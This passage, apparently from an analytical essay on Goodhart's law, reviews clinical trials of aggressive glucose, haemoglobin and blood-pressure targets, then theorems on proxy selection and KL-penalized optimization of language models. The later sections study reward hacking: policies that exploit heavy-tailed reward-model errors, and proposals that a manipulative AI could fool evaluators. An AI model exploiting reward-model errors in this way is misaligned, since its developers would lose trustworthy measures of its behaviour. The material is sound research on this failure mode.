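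The evidence that the lower target increased deaths is not overwhelming. The confidence interval for the original comparison barely excludes 1, and other trials did not reproduce the result. *Hypoglycaemia, Abnormal Lipids, and Cardiovascular Disease among Chinese with Type 2 Diabetes* describes ADVANCE, which set a target below 6.5% and found similar mortality in both groups. A third trial, VADT, found a small increase in deaths that could have been due to chance.

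ACCORD patients had also had diabetes for a median of ten years, while UKPDS patients were newly diagnosed. The two trials therefore don't trace a single curve, unlike the tomato experiment. Lowering HbA1c from 7.9% to 7.0% might have helped ACCORD patients less, and aiming below 6.0% might have harmed UKPDS patients less.

### Haemoglobin in chronic kidney disease

Kidneys make erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Damaged kidneys make too little, so most patients with chronic kidney disease develop anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin. Remuzzi and Ingelfinger (2006), in *Correction of Anemia*, recall that these patients often needed blood transfusions until manufactured erythropoietin became available in the late 1980s.

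*Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) cites studies in which treating anaemia improved patients' quality of life and ability to exercise and reduced their need for transfusions. Observational studies and small trials also linked haemoglobin above 12 grams per decilitre (g/dL) with fewer cardiovascular complications and deaths. An American guideline had recently raised the upper end of its target range from 12 to 13 g/dL.

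Singh and colleagues ran the CHOIR trial to test whether a higher target would prevent such complications. They enrolled 1,432 patients with kidney disease and haemoglobin below 11 g/dL who were not on dialysis. One group had a target of 13.5 g/dL and the other 11.3, values the investigators had raised slightly after about a quarter of the patients had enrolled. Mean haemoglobin rose by 1.2 g/dL in the lower-target group and by 2.5 in the higher-target group, where it reached 12.6, still short of the target.

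Over a median of 16 months, 125 patients with the higher target died, had a heart attack or stroke, or went to hospital with heart failure, compared with 97 patients with the lower target (hazard ratio 1.34, 1.03 to 1.74). Quality of life improved about equally in both groups. The trial's safety board recommended stopping it early because the higher target had less than a 5% chance of showing a benefit by the planned end.

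CHOIR has weaknesses. By chance, more patients in the higher-target group had a history of high blood pressure or heart bypass surgery. About 38% of all patients left the trial early without having a counted event, many because they started dialysis or received a transplant.

The CREATE trial, published at the same time, also did not support the higher target. *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* (2006) describes the trial, which compared hemoglobin targets of 13.0 to 15.0 and 10.5 to 11.5 in 603 patients. NEJM Clinician reports first cardiovascular events in 19.3% of the higher group and 15.6% of the lower, a difference that could be due to chance. More patients in the higher group started dialysis, but that group also reported a better quality of life in the first year.

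TREAT was larger than both and compared treatment with a placebo. Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues (2009), in *A trial of darbepoetin alfa in type 2 diabetes*, assigned 4,038 patients with diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia to darbepoetin or a placebo. Darbepoetin is a longer-acting relative of erythropoietin, and the haemoglobin target for patients assigned to it was about 13 g/dL. Patients on placebo received darbepoetin only if their haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL. Median haemoglobin during the trial was 12.5 g/dL in the darbepoetin group and 10.6 g/dL in the placebo group. The trial ran to its planned end.

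| Outcome in TREAT | Darbepoetin (2,012 patients) | Placebo (2,026 patients) | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiovascular event | 632 | 602 | 1.05 (0.94 to 1.17) |
| Death or kidney failure | 652 | 618 | 1.06 (0.95 to 1.19) |
| Stroke | 101 | 53 | 1.92 (1.38 to 2.68) |
| Red-cell transfusion | 297 | 496 | not reported |

For every 1,000 patients, darbepoetin spared roughly 100 a transfusion and caused a stroke in about 24. Patients on darbepoetin also felt slightly less tired. Pfeffer and colleagues conclude that many people making the decision will think the risk outweighs the benefits. The American College of Cardiology's *Trial to Reduce Cardiovascular Events With Aranesp Therapy* (2010) also reports more blood clots and advises against routine use in such patients.

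The statistical evidence for extra strokes in TREAT is much stronger than the evidence for extra deaths in ACCORD. But TREAT compared a target of 13 with mostly leaving patients untreated unless their anaemia was severe, so it doesn't show whether a target of 11 would also have caused extra strokes.

### Blood pressure, where going further helped

Systolic blood pressure is the pressure in the arteries when the heart contracts, measured in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). By 2010, trials had clearly shown that lowering it below 150 in people with high blood pressure prevents strokes and heart disease. Observational studies found that risk rises steadily above about 115, so a lower target looked promising, as more aggressive targets had for glucose and haemoglobin.

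The Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT) compared a systolic pressure target below 120 mm Hg with one below 140. It enrolled 9,361 people aged 50 or over with systolic pressure of at least 130 and increased cardiovascular risk, but without diabetes or a previous stroke. After one year, average systolic pressure was 121.4 in the lower-target group and 136.2 in the higher-target group.

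The main outcome combined heart attacks and other acute coronary problems, strokes, heart failure and cardiovascular death. It occurred in 243 people with the lower target and 319 with the higher one, a hazard ratio of 0.75 (0.64 to 0.89). In total, 155 people died with the lower target and 210 with the higher one, a hazard ratio of 0.73 (0.60 to 0.90). The trial's sponsor ended the treatment comparison after a median of 3.26 years because the lower target was clearly better.

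The lower target still did some harm. About 4.1% of the lower-target group had acute kidney injury as a serious adverse event, against 2.5% of the other group, and dangerously low blood pressure was also more common. *Review of Blood Pressure Control in Vulnerable Older Adults* reports that the lower target reduced deaths by 33% even among participants aged 75 or over. Some of the benefit depended on continuing the treatment. GPnotebook's *Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial* reports that heart failure was more common in the lower-target group after the intervention ended.

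SPRINT excluded people with diabetes, so its result might not have applied to them. ACCORD had tested the same two blood pressure targets in 4,733 of its patients. With the lower target, it found a 12% lower rate of its main outcome, which could have been chance, and 41% fewer strokes. Two large Chinese trials published in 2024 repeated the comparison. ESPRIT enrolled 11,255 people at high cardiovascular risk, including many with diabetes or a previous stroke, and found a hazard ratio of 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) for its main outcome. BPROAD enrolled 12,821 people with type 2 diabetes, much like the patients for whom ACCORD's glucose target was too ambitious, and found that the lower blood pressure target helped them, with a hazard ratio of 0.79 (0.69 to 0.90).

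### Harm from the value and harm from the means

The main objection to using ACCORD, CHOIR and TREAT as evidence about extreme values is that none of these trials changed the value alone. The investigators randomized the target or the drug, and patients took more medicine to reach the target, which means the medicine could also have affected their health in other ways. *Harm from the value* would occur however patients reached it, while *harm from the means*, which comes from the treatment's side effects, would disappear if patients could reach the same value harmlessly.

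For glucose, the secondary analyses give little support to the idea that low HbA1c itself caused harm. Riddle and colleagues found that in ACCORD's intensive group, patients with higher average HbA1c died more often, with a hazard ratio of 1.66 (1.46 to 1.89) per percentage point. Intensive treatment seemed more dangerous than standard treatment only for patients whose average stayed above 7%. If low HbA1c had been killing people, the extra deaths should have been among patients who reached low values.

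But that comparison wasn't randomized. Patients whose HbA1c stayed high despite aggressive treatment may have been sicker to begin with or missed more doses. Riddle and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients but still urge caution, partly because they planned the analysis after the trial had started.

Severe low blood sugar, or *hypoglycaemia*, was an obvious possible explanation, since it can cause seizures, coma and death. Bonds, Miller and colleagues (2010), in *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes*, found that 15.9% of the intensive group and 5.0% of the standard group had at least one episode that required help. In both groups, patients who had such an episode were more likely to die than those who did not.

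Most of the extra deaths in ACCORD's intensive group were among patients with no recorded episode of severe hypoglycaemia. Of these patients, 4.7% in the intensive group died, compared with 3.6% in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 1.21 (0.99 to 1.48). That difference accounts for about 45 of the roughly 56 extra deaths. Reviewers who examined each death judged only one to be definitely related to hypoglycaemia. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* says that people considered ACCORD's harm to be related to hypoglycaemia, but Bonds and colleagues conclude that severe episodes do not appear to explain it. Their counts would miss episodes that nobody noticed, such as some during sleep.

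Insulin was another suspected cause of the deaths. Siraj, Rubin and colleagues (2015), in *Insulin Dose and Cardiovascular Mortality in the ACCORD Trial*, found that cardiovascular deaths rose with the dose, with a hazard ratio of 1.83 (1.45 to 2.31) for each additional daily unit per kilogram of body weight. The ratio fell to 1.21 (0.92 to 1.60) after they adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, and to 0.99 after they also adjusted for treatment group and other factors. Higher doses had looked dangerous largely because doctors prescribed more insulin to sicker patients.

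*Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a later reanalysis of ACCORD, adjusts for patients who switched treatment and finds that intensive treatment reduced deaths. The randomized comparison found more deaths with intensive treatment, so this conclusion depends on the adjustment being right. ADVANCE is better evidence that the HbA1c level itself isn't deadly, because its intensive group reached about 6.5%, almost the same as ACCORD's, without extra deaths. No one has established what caused the extra deaths in ACCORD.

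In CHOIR, patients with the higher target received an average of 11,215 units of the drug a week, against 6,276 for those with the lower target. Szczech and colleagues reported in 2008 that high doses were associated with more deaths and cardiovascular events. Among patients who reached their assigned target, they found no added risk from the higher one. This is also consistent with the drug, rather than the higher haemoglobin level, causing the harm, but the analysis has the same weakness as that of HbA1c, since patients who respond poorly to the drug tend to be sicker. *Stroke in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Skali, Parving and colleagues, 2011) found that neither the dose nor the haemoglobin level explained the additional strokes in TREAT.

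The objection therefore defeats the narrow claim that these trials show survival falling once HbA1c drops below some number or haemoglobin rises above one. It does much less to defend the rule that acting on a cause of the goal brings improvement. A doctor can't set a patient's HbA1c to 6.4% directly, only prescribe treatments that lower it, and a more ambitious target usually requires more treatment. The randomized trials measured the total effect of pursuing a target, which is exactly what a hospital needs to know when choosing one. Whether the treatment or the value itself caused the harm matters more for the remedy. If the treatment did, a safer drug might make the same target beneficial, but it wouldn't remove harm caused by the value.

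In SPRINT too, pursuing a lower target took more drugs, an average of 2.8 per person instead of 1.8. The extra drugs probably caused some of the harm, but the benefit was larger.

### What the earlier data could not settle

Before these trials, the case for more ambitious targets looked similar for blood pressure, glucose and haemoglobin. Treatment helped patients with bad values, and observational studies suggested that even better values would bring more benefit. Someone applying the causal rule would have approved all three targets. The blood pressure target reduced deaths, the glucose target appears to have increased them, and the haemoglobin target in TREAT nearly doubled strokes without reducing deaths or cardiovascular events overall.

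A causal effect measured in one range may therefore reverse in another. Unlike in the running club example, nobody has a formula for how a treatment target affects survival, so doctors couldn't calculate the best target in advance. Lowering blood pressure must eventually reduce survival, since no one can live with a blood pressure of zero. To find out whether 120 was already too low, doctors had to treat thousands of people to that target and count the deaths.

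These trials can't show how often ambitious targets backfire, because they are a few well-known cases and not a random sample. Most of them also compared only two targets, which is too few to find the one with the best outcomes. The best systolic target for SPRINT's participants could be 120, 110 or something in between, and a trial that aimed for 100 would again be outside the range anyone had tested.

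## Theorems on selecting for a proxy with error

Doctors had no formula for calculating the best treatment target, but mathematicians can calculate turning points if they assume one. Most theorems about Goodhart's law assume that the proxy is the goal plus an error, U = V + e, and that optimizing means keeping only the cases whose proxy value is at least some threshold t. The theorems concern how E[V | U ≥ t], the average goal value among the remaining cases, changes as t rises.

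The theorems' conclusions depend only on how often each combination of goal and error values occurs, not on what causes what, so they apply equally to proxies that cause the goal.

### Normal goal and normal error

Suppose a college admits applicants by test score, and a score is the applicant's ability plus luck on the day. Ability and luck both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They are also *independent*, which means that knowing an applicant's ability gives no information about their luck. Since ability and luck vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score:

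E[V | U = u] = u/2.

If the variances differ, the half becomes Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)).

If the college admits the top 10%, their average score is 2.5 and their average ability is 1.2. If it admits only the top one in 10,000, the averages are 5.6 and 2.8. If the college could rank applicants by ability itself, the top one in 10,000 would have an average ability of 4.0. In this kind of failure, called regressional Goodhart, the admitted applicants are less able than their scores suggest, but a higher threshold always raises their average ability. A college that knows both variances can correct for the shortfall by halving every score.

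In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas (2023) present this calculation as an objection to the belief that optimizing an imperfect proxy hard enough always fails. They accept the calculation but consider its conclusion too optimistic because it assumes normal distributions.

In the normal case, the correlation between score and ability falls as the threshold rises, from 0.71 among all applicants to 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.22 among the top one in 10,000. Admitted applicants have similar scores, and the small differences between them are a poor guide to ability. A college that looked only at this correlation might conclude that the test had stopped working, even though raising the threshold would still help.

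### How the tail of the error changes the outcome

If the threshold is 10, an applicant with ability 0 needs 10 points of luck to get in, and one with ability 1 needs 9. If luck follows a standard normal distribution, the abler applicant is about 15,000 times as likely to get in.

If luck instead follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the abler applicant is about 2.7 times as likely to get in at every high threshold. If luck follows a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², the abler applicant is 23% more likely to get in at a threshold of 10, but only 0.2% more likely at a threshold of 1,000. Under this power law, extreme luck is common enough that ability hardly affects who gets in at very high thresholds.

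El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove how selecting for the proxy affects the goal for each kind of error, when the error is independent of the goal. In the example in the table below, the goal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and all three errors have a standard deviation of 0.087, so the correlation between proxy and goal is about 0.96 in every column. In the last column, the chance that the error exceeds x is (0.1/x)³.

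| Fraction kept | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, exponential error | Expected goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 8% | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

Someone who had never kept fewer than 30% of cases couldn't tell from the results which column they were in.

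With exponential error, raising the threshold beyond the highest possible goal value neither raises nor lowers the average goal value of the selected cases. Every case then needs a positive error to pass, and a higher threshold reduces every case's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of selected cases stays the same.

With power-law error, the average goal peaks when about 8% of cases remain and then falls back towards 0.5, its value before any selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain this by the fact that, under a power law, the higher the minimum an error must exceed, the further it exceeds that minimum on average. In the last column of the table, errors known to exceed x average 1.5x. If the threshold is 2, a case with the best possible goal, 1, needs an error of at least 1. The cases that meet this have an average error of 1.5 and an average proxy value of 2.5. A case with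 the worst possible goal, 0, needs an error of at least 2, and the cases that meet this average 3 for both error and proxy value. The worst selected cases therefore have the highest proxy values on average, so raising the threshold removes good cases faster than bad ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also draw a rule of thumb from the power-law case. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. If the error is independent of the goal and ρ is their proxy's correlation with the goal, then

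ε = √(1/ρ² − 1).

The rule is to keep at least a fraction ε of cases. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least the top 48% (the paper prints 49%), and with a correlation of 0.99, at least the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Normal errors allow much stronger selection. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula for that case, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until selection reaches roughly one case in 50 billion.

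The rule is only a rough guide, even in the case it comes from. In the table ε is 0.3, so following the rule means keeping at least 30%, where the expected goal is 0.84. Keeping 8% would have given 0.92, and even keeping 1% would have done no worse than keeping 30%. The rule also assumes that the goal has an upper limit. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power-law distribution too, with a lighter tail than the error's, the harm in their example began only when about one case in 4 million was kept, although ε was 1/256. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases approaches 1, so the proxy gets better as selection becomes stricter.

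### Two general theorems

Apart from their theorems about KL penalties, Kwa and colleagues prove two results that don't require a particular formula for the distribution of the goal or the error. Both results assume that the goal and the error are independent and that the goal has a finite mean.

The theorem for heavy-tailed errors makes two further assumptions. The error must be *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: for large x, the sum of two independent errors exceeds x about twice as often as a single error does. The goal's tail must also be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. Formally, for some p > 1,

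tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(e > t) → 0.

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows, so the average value of the goal under very strong selection is approximately the same as with no selection.

The reason is that a huge sum almost always gets its size from its heavy-tailed part, as in the earlier example of power-law draws. The proof divides the cases that pass a very high threshold by their goal value. A goal value close to the threshold is much rarer than an error that large. Cases in which the goal value and the error are both moderately large are also rare, because a single huge error is more likely. Cases with extremely low goal values are too rare to affect the average. The remaining cases have ordinary goal values and huge errors. Because the error's tail is so flat, a slightly higher goal value barely raises a case's chance of passing, so the goal values of these cases have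 almost the same distribution as before selection.

The theorem for light-tailed errors requires that P(e > t + 1) / P(e > t) tends to 0, meaning that as t grows, errors above t + 1 become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t. Normal errors and errors with an upper limit satisfy this. If the goal has no upper limit, its expected value given a proxy score of at least t, E[V | U ≥ t], then grows without limit as t increases, however light the goal's tail is. This growth can be slow. If the goal and error are normal and the error's standard deviation is ten times the goal's, raising the proxy by 101 points raises the expected goal by one.

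Neither theorem covers errors with an exponential tail, which are on the border between the two cases. For example, if the goal is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 0.5, the expected goal levels off at 2.

The heavy-tailed theorem also covers a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang could study only numerically, in which the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is log-normal (its logarithm is normally distributed). In their computations the goal rose, fell, and then rose again to a new high, although they warned that the numbers might be unreliable. The theorem applies because log-normal errors are subexponential and a goal with an upper limit has no tail. So even if the second rise is real, the expected goal must eventually return to 0.5.

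*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical appendix to Kwa and Thomas's post, proves that if the error is independent of the goal, selection can't push the expected goal below its original average, which is what choosing at random would give. For any fixed error x, selecting at threshold t keeps only the cases whose goal value is at least t − x, and discarding the lowest values can't reduce the average of the rest. Since this is true for every x, it is also true overall. Selection can still waste effort and lose what milder selection had gained.

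### When the error depends on the goal

That guarantee no longer holds once the error depends on the goal, even if the proxy is right on average for every goal value. Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 plans. Of these, 990 have values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the evaluator scores them exactly. The other ten are disasters with a value of −100, and each is equally likely to be scored 200 points too high or 200 points too low. A plan chosen at random is worth about 4 on average. But about five of the disasters score 100, so the highest-scoring plan is almost certainly a disaster.

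El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected goal value can fall without limit as selection on the proxy becomes stricter. In their example, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is slightly heavier where the goal value is lower. Checking only the mean and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

Light tails don't guarantee success either. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal goal and a proxy that is exact except when the goal is between −1 and 1, where the proxy has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. If every case had this error, independently of the goal, the expected goal would rise without limit, by 0.2 for each point of the proxy. Making the proxy exact for the best cases stops this rise, because the highest scores then go to mediocre cases with large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected goal returns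 to 0. The correct limit is 1, since selection still favours the best of the mediocre cases, but they are right that the more accurate proxy led to a worse result.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two kinds of dependence in detail. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal with covariance c. For high thresholds,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(e) + 2c).

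If Var(V) is 1 and Var(e) is 0.5, the expected goal rises by 0.67 per point of threshold when c is 0, by 0.62 when c is 0.3, and by 0.78 when c is −0.3. A negative covariance makes the goal rise faster because good cases then tend to get scores that are too low, so a case that still scores highly is likely to be very good. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the expected goal keeps rising. This assumption is stronger than necessary. Under the formula, the expected goal falls only if Var(V) + c is negative. That sum is the covariance between the goal and the proxy, and nobody would choose a proxy that was negatively correlated with the goal from the start.

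Their second kind of dependence is much more dangerous. The goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error tends to be largest where the goal is close to zero, its lowest possible value. Given a goal of v, the chance that the error exceeds x is

exp(−v · ((x/η)ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)) for x ≥ η.

Averaged over all goals, this gives a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is (η/x)ᵇ⁻¹. With b = 5 and η = 1, the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.88, which most people would consider very good. The table shows the effect of selection in that case.

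| Fraction kept | Expected goal |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000003 |

In a test that picked the highest-scoring of 1,000 cases on the proxy, the goal would rise to more than six times its average, but picking the highest-scoring of 100,000 would leave the goal near zero.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that at high thresholds the expected goal in this example is approximately (η/t)ᵇ⁻¹. A larger b gives the error a lighter tail and makes the expected goal fall faster as the threshold rises, which is the opposite of what the results for independent errors might suggest. But this comparison uses the same threshold for each b, and the same threshold keeps far fewer cases when b is larger. With η = 1, a threshold of 100 keeps about one case in 10,000 if b is 3, and one in 100 million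 if b is 5. If the same fraction is kept for each b, the difference disappears under very strong selection, because the expected goal is then about equal to that fraction.

The two papers define "weak" and "strong" differently. In 2024 El-Mhamdi and Hoang defined them by the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases. Goodhart's law is weak if this correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative. In 2025 Majka and El-Mhamdi defined them by the expected goal. The law is strong if the goal falls to its lowest possible value and weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum. They call it benign if the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum, or grows without limit if it has no maximum. The case with normal distributions is therefore weak under the 2024 definitions and benign under the 2025 ones. A goal with an upper limit and an independent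 power-law error is strong under the 2024 definitions but weak under the 2025 ones, because the goal returns only to its average.

### Proxies that fail in new situations

In a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a reader objected that independent noise is the wrong model for the failures people worry about most. The reader argued that a proxy is typically a good approximation in the ordinary situations that led people to choose it, but elsewhere it may be unrelated to the goal or negatively correlated with it. For example, smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world where lifelike models of humans far outnumber humans. An expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but perhaps not one written with superhuman skill at manipulation.

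Kwa and Thomas had already named two strong assumptions in their post, that the error is independent of the goal and that optimizing works like selecting the cases that happen to score highly. They expect more complicated plans to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate, which would link the spread of the goal to that of the error. The link can also be favourable, since some very good work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check. In the discussion, they defended independence as a reasonable simplification. A plan can earn approval for features that make it better and for features that don't, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone. If the two kinds of feature vary separately, the error is roughly independent of the goal. One of them also agreed that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall, but said that they had set out to model the regressional kind.

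The reader's objection is right about the running club, where u hours of training gave a fitness of u − u²/20. The error is u²/20, which is at most 0.8 for members who train up to 4 hours but 24.2 at 22 hours. None of this error is random, so it doesn't depend on how often extreme values occur by chance. The theorems that assume independence don't apply to the club, and they couldn't have been used to predict that its members would end up less fit than they started.

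Those theorems are about regressional failure. They include El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results for exponential, normal and power-law errors and both general theorems by Kwa and colleagues. With heavy tails, regressional failure can cancel all the benefits of selection, but it can't push the goal below its starting point. Majka and El-Mhamdi's jointly normal case does allow dependence, but joint normality makes the expected goal a straight-line function of the proxy at every value, which rules out extremal failure.

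The results that bear on extremal failure are El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of a goal that falls without limit and Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of a goal that falls to its minimum. Both show that a proxy can correlate well with the goal overall and still select terrible cases at the extreme. But the mathematicians constructed each distribution for this purpose, so the examples prove that such failures are possible but don't indicate how common they are.

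El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation in which a recommendation algorithm adjusts what it shows a user over 100 rounds, and the user's tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy is the user's predicted satisfaction, but the prediction greatly underestimates the drift. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differed in how large a step they took after each response. Across these versions, the proxy and true satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The best version had a true satisfaction of 56,539, while the version that the proxy ranked first had 986. The error came from a wrong assumption about how users behave, and it was far from independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

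In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much bolder conclusion from the same theorems. They argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimization, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on how far they optimize. They reason that the error can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves out, so the error's tail is unlikely to be lighter than the goal's. They acknowledge that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions, and that nobody can observe the error's tail when the goal has no formula.

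This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show which outcome is the default. A heavier tail on an independent error implies only that the goal returns to its average. Maier and colleagues conclude that a system's behaviour will become "progressively opposed to what was intended", but that conclusion also requires showing that the largest errors occur where the goal is worst. Whether they do depends on the particular proxy and system, and these theorems don't cover that question.

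## Theorems on KL constraints and stricter limits

The theorems on selection above a threshold leave out the KL penalty, the main safeguard developers use when training a language model. Several other theorems describe when this penalty protects the goal. Both sets apply whether or not the proxy causes the goal.

### Penalties and caps

A reward model learns from comparisons of outputs similar to the base policy's, so its scores are most reliable on such outputs. According to Kwa and colleagues, the KL penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage from the reward model's errors by keeping the policy close to the base policy. Beirami and colleagues mention that staying close also largely preserves the model's existing abilities.

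With a *penalty*, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[U] − β · D(π ‖ π₀),

where E_π[U] is the average proxy score under π and D is the KL divergence. With a *cap*, training maximizes E_π[U] alone, but only among policies whose divergence is at most a fixed number of nats. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, sets out both problems and gives solutions of the same form:

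π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(U/β) over the base policy's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. If the divergence is capped, β is set so that the new policy uses all of the permitted divergence. If β is 1 and one output scores 2 points more than another, the reweighting multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(2), or about 7.4, in favor of the higher-scoring output.

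A little algebra shows why no policy does better. The penalized objective equals

β · ln Z − β · D(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π. A divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π = π*. This argument requires Z to be finite.

The scale of a reward model's scores affects the best policy under a penalty but not under a cap. Under a penalty, doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving β, and if the scores are normally distributed, the divergence becomes four times as large. So fixing β doesn't directly determine how far the policy moves. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, which makes the penalty work much like a cap.

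### A KL limit on a proxy with a peak

Suppose the proxy, u, measures how much detail a model puts into its answers, and the goal follows the running club's formula, V = u − u²/20. More detail improves answers up to u = 10 and makes them worse after that. Under the base policy, u is normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 1, so the average goal value is 1.75.

Reweighting this distribution by exp(u/β) gives a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of 2 + 1/β. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 1/(2β²).

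| β | KL (nats) | Average u | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 3.15 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 6 | 4.15 |
| 1/8 | 32 | 10 | 4.95 |
| 1/12 | 72 | 14 | 4.15 |
| 1/16 | 128 | 18 | 1.75 |
| 1/20 | 200 | 22 | −2.25 |

A KL cap below 32 nats prevents overoptimization completely, and any cap below 128 nats leaves the goal higher than under the base policy. So a KL cap can protect against extremal Goodhart.

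However, to choose the cap, the developer has to know roughly where the turning point is, which can't be worked out from the divergence. If the formula were V = u − u²/40, the turning point would be at 162 nats, and a cap of 32 nats would limit the goal to 7.5 when it could have reached 10.0. Under the base policy, u accounts for more than 99% of the variation in V with either formula, so a developer looking at ordinary outputs would have little reason to prefer one cap over the other.

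### Heavy-tailed proxies

At 32 nats, the average of u has risen by 8 standard deviations, and no other policy could have raised it further at that divergence. Mroueh shows that if the proxy is normally distributed under the base policy with standard deviation σ, or has similarly light tails, every policy satisfies

E_π[U] − E_π₀[U] ≤ σ · √(2D).

A divergence of 0.15 nats, for example, can raise the average of a normal proxy by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

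The bound follows from a more general inequality. For any quantity X and any positive number s,

E_π[X] ≤ (D + ln E_π₀[exp(sX)]) / s.

If X is light-tailed, the right-hand side is finite for some s, so limiting the divergence also limits the average of X. Kwa and colleagues prove this in Theorem 2, along with the result that the average approaches its original value as the divergence goes to zero. If X is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(sX) is infinite for every s, and the inequality sets no limit.

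Theorem 1 proves that when the original distribution is heavy-tailed, a limit on KL divergence does not limit the average. For any number M and any ε > 0, some other distribution has an average above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

To see how, take a proxy that follows a Pareto distribution, a power law, with scale 1 and shape 3. The chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x above 1, and the average score is 1.5. Scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs, and they average 1,500. Suppose a new policy raises their total probability to 1% and leaves everything else in its old proportions. The average score rises by about 15, and the divergence is

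0.01 · ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · ln 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats.

That is a rise of about 17 standard deviations, for the same divergence that could raise a normal proxy by at most 0.55.

The same increase requires less divergence further into the tail. Scores above 1,000,000 occur once in 10¹⁸ outputs and average 1,500,000. Raising their probability to 0.001% also increases the average score by 15, but the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The new policy makes these outputs 10¹³ times more likely, but KL multiplies the logarithm of that factor, about 30, by the new probability of such an output, 0.001%. A policy that exceeds 1,000,000 in 0.1% of its outputs raises the average by 1,500 with a divergence of about 0.03 nats.

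Theorem 3 extends this from distributions of scores to language models, which choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The proof starts with a distribution over complete texts in which the score alone determines how much more likely each text becomes. It then gives each next token the probability it has in this distribution, given the text so far. A model that follows these probabilities reproduces the distribution, and the divergence is as small as it was for the scores. The proof works because the reward depends only on the finished text.

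If the goal is light-tailed, Theorem 2 applies to it even when the proxy is heavy-tailed. For a normally distributed goal, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can move the average by at most about 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. In a corollary, Kwa and colleagues combine the theorems to show that when the goal is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy score grows without limit while their divergence shrinks to zero and their goal ends no higher than under the base policy. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. Despite the name, the goal doesn't collapse, but optimization fails to improve it. The goal could collapse at a small divergence if it had a heavy lower tail, meaning that extremely bad outcomes were not rare enough.

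### Whether training would find these policies

The theorems show that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues stress that they are only one of many families of high-scoring policies. For a heavy-tailed proxy, the average of exp(U/β) is infinite, so the penalized problem has no best policy and the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think the divergence is more likely to keep growing along with the proxy score than to shrink to zero. If both keep growing, the goal's value could grow too.

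Training would also have to discover the extreme outputs. A procedure that learns only from sampled outputs would almost certainly never sample an output that the base policy produces once in 10¹⁸ tries. A score of a million among scores that average 1.5 would also be easy to notice in the training records. The danger is greater if training can approach such outputs in small steps that each raise the score, or if the model can infer which outputs the reward model would score highly.

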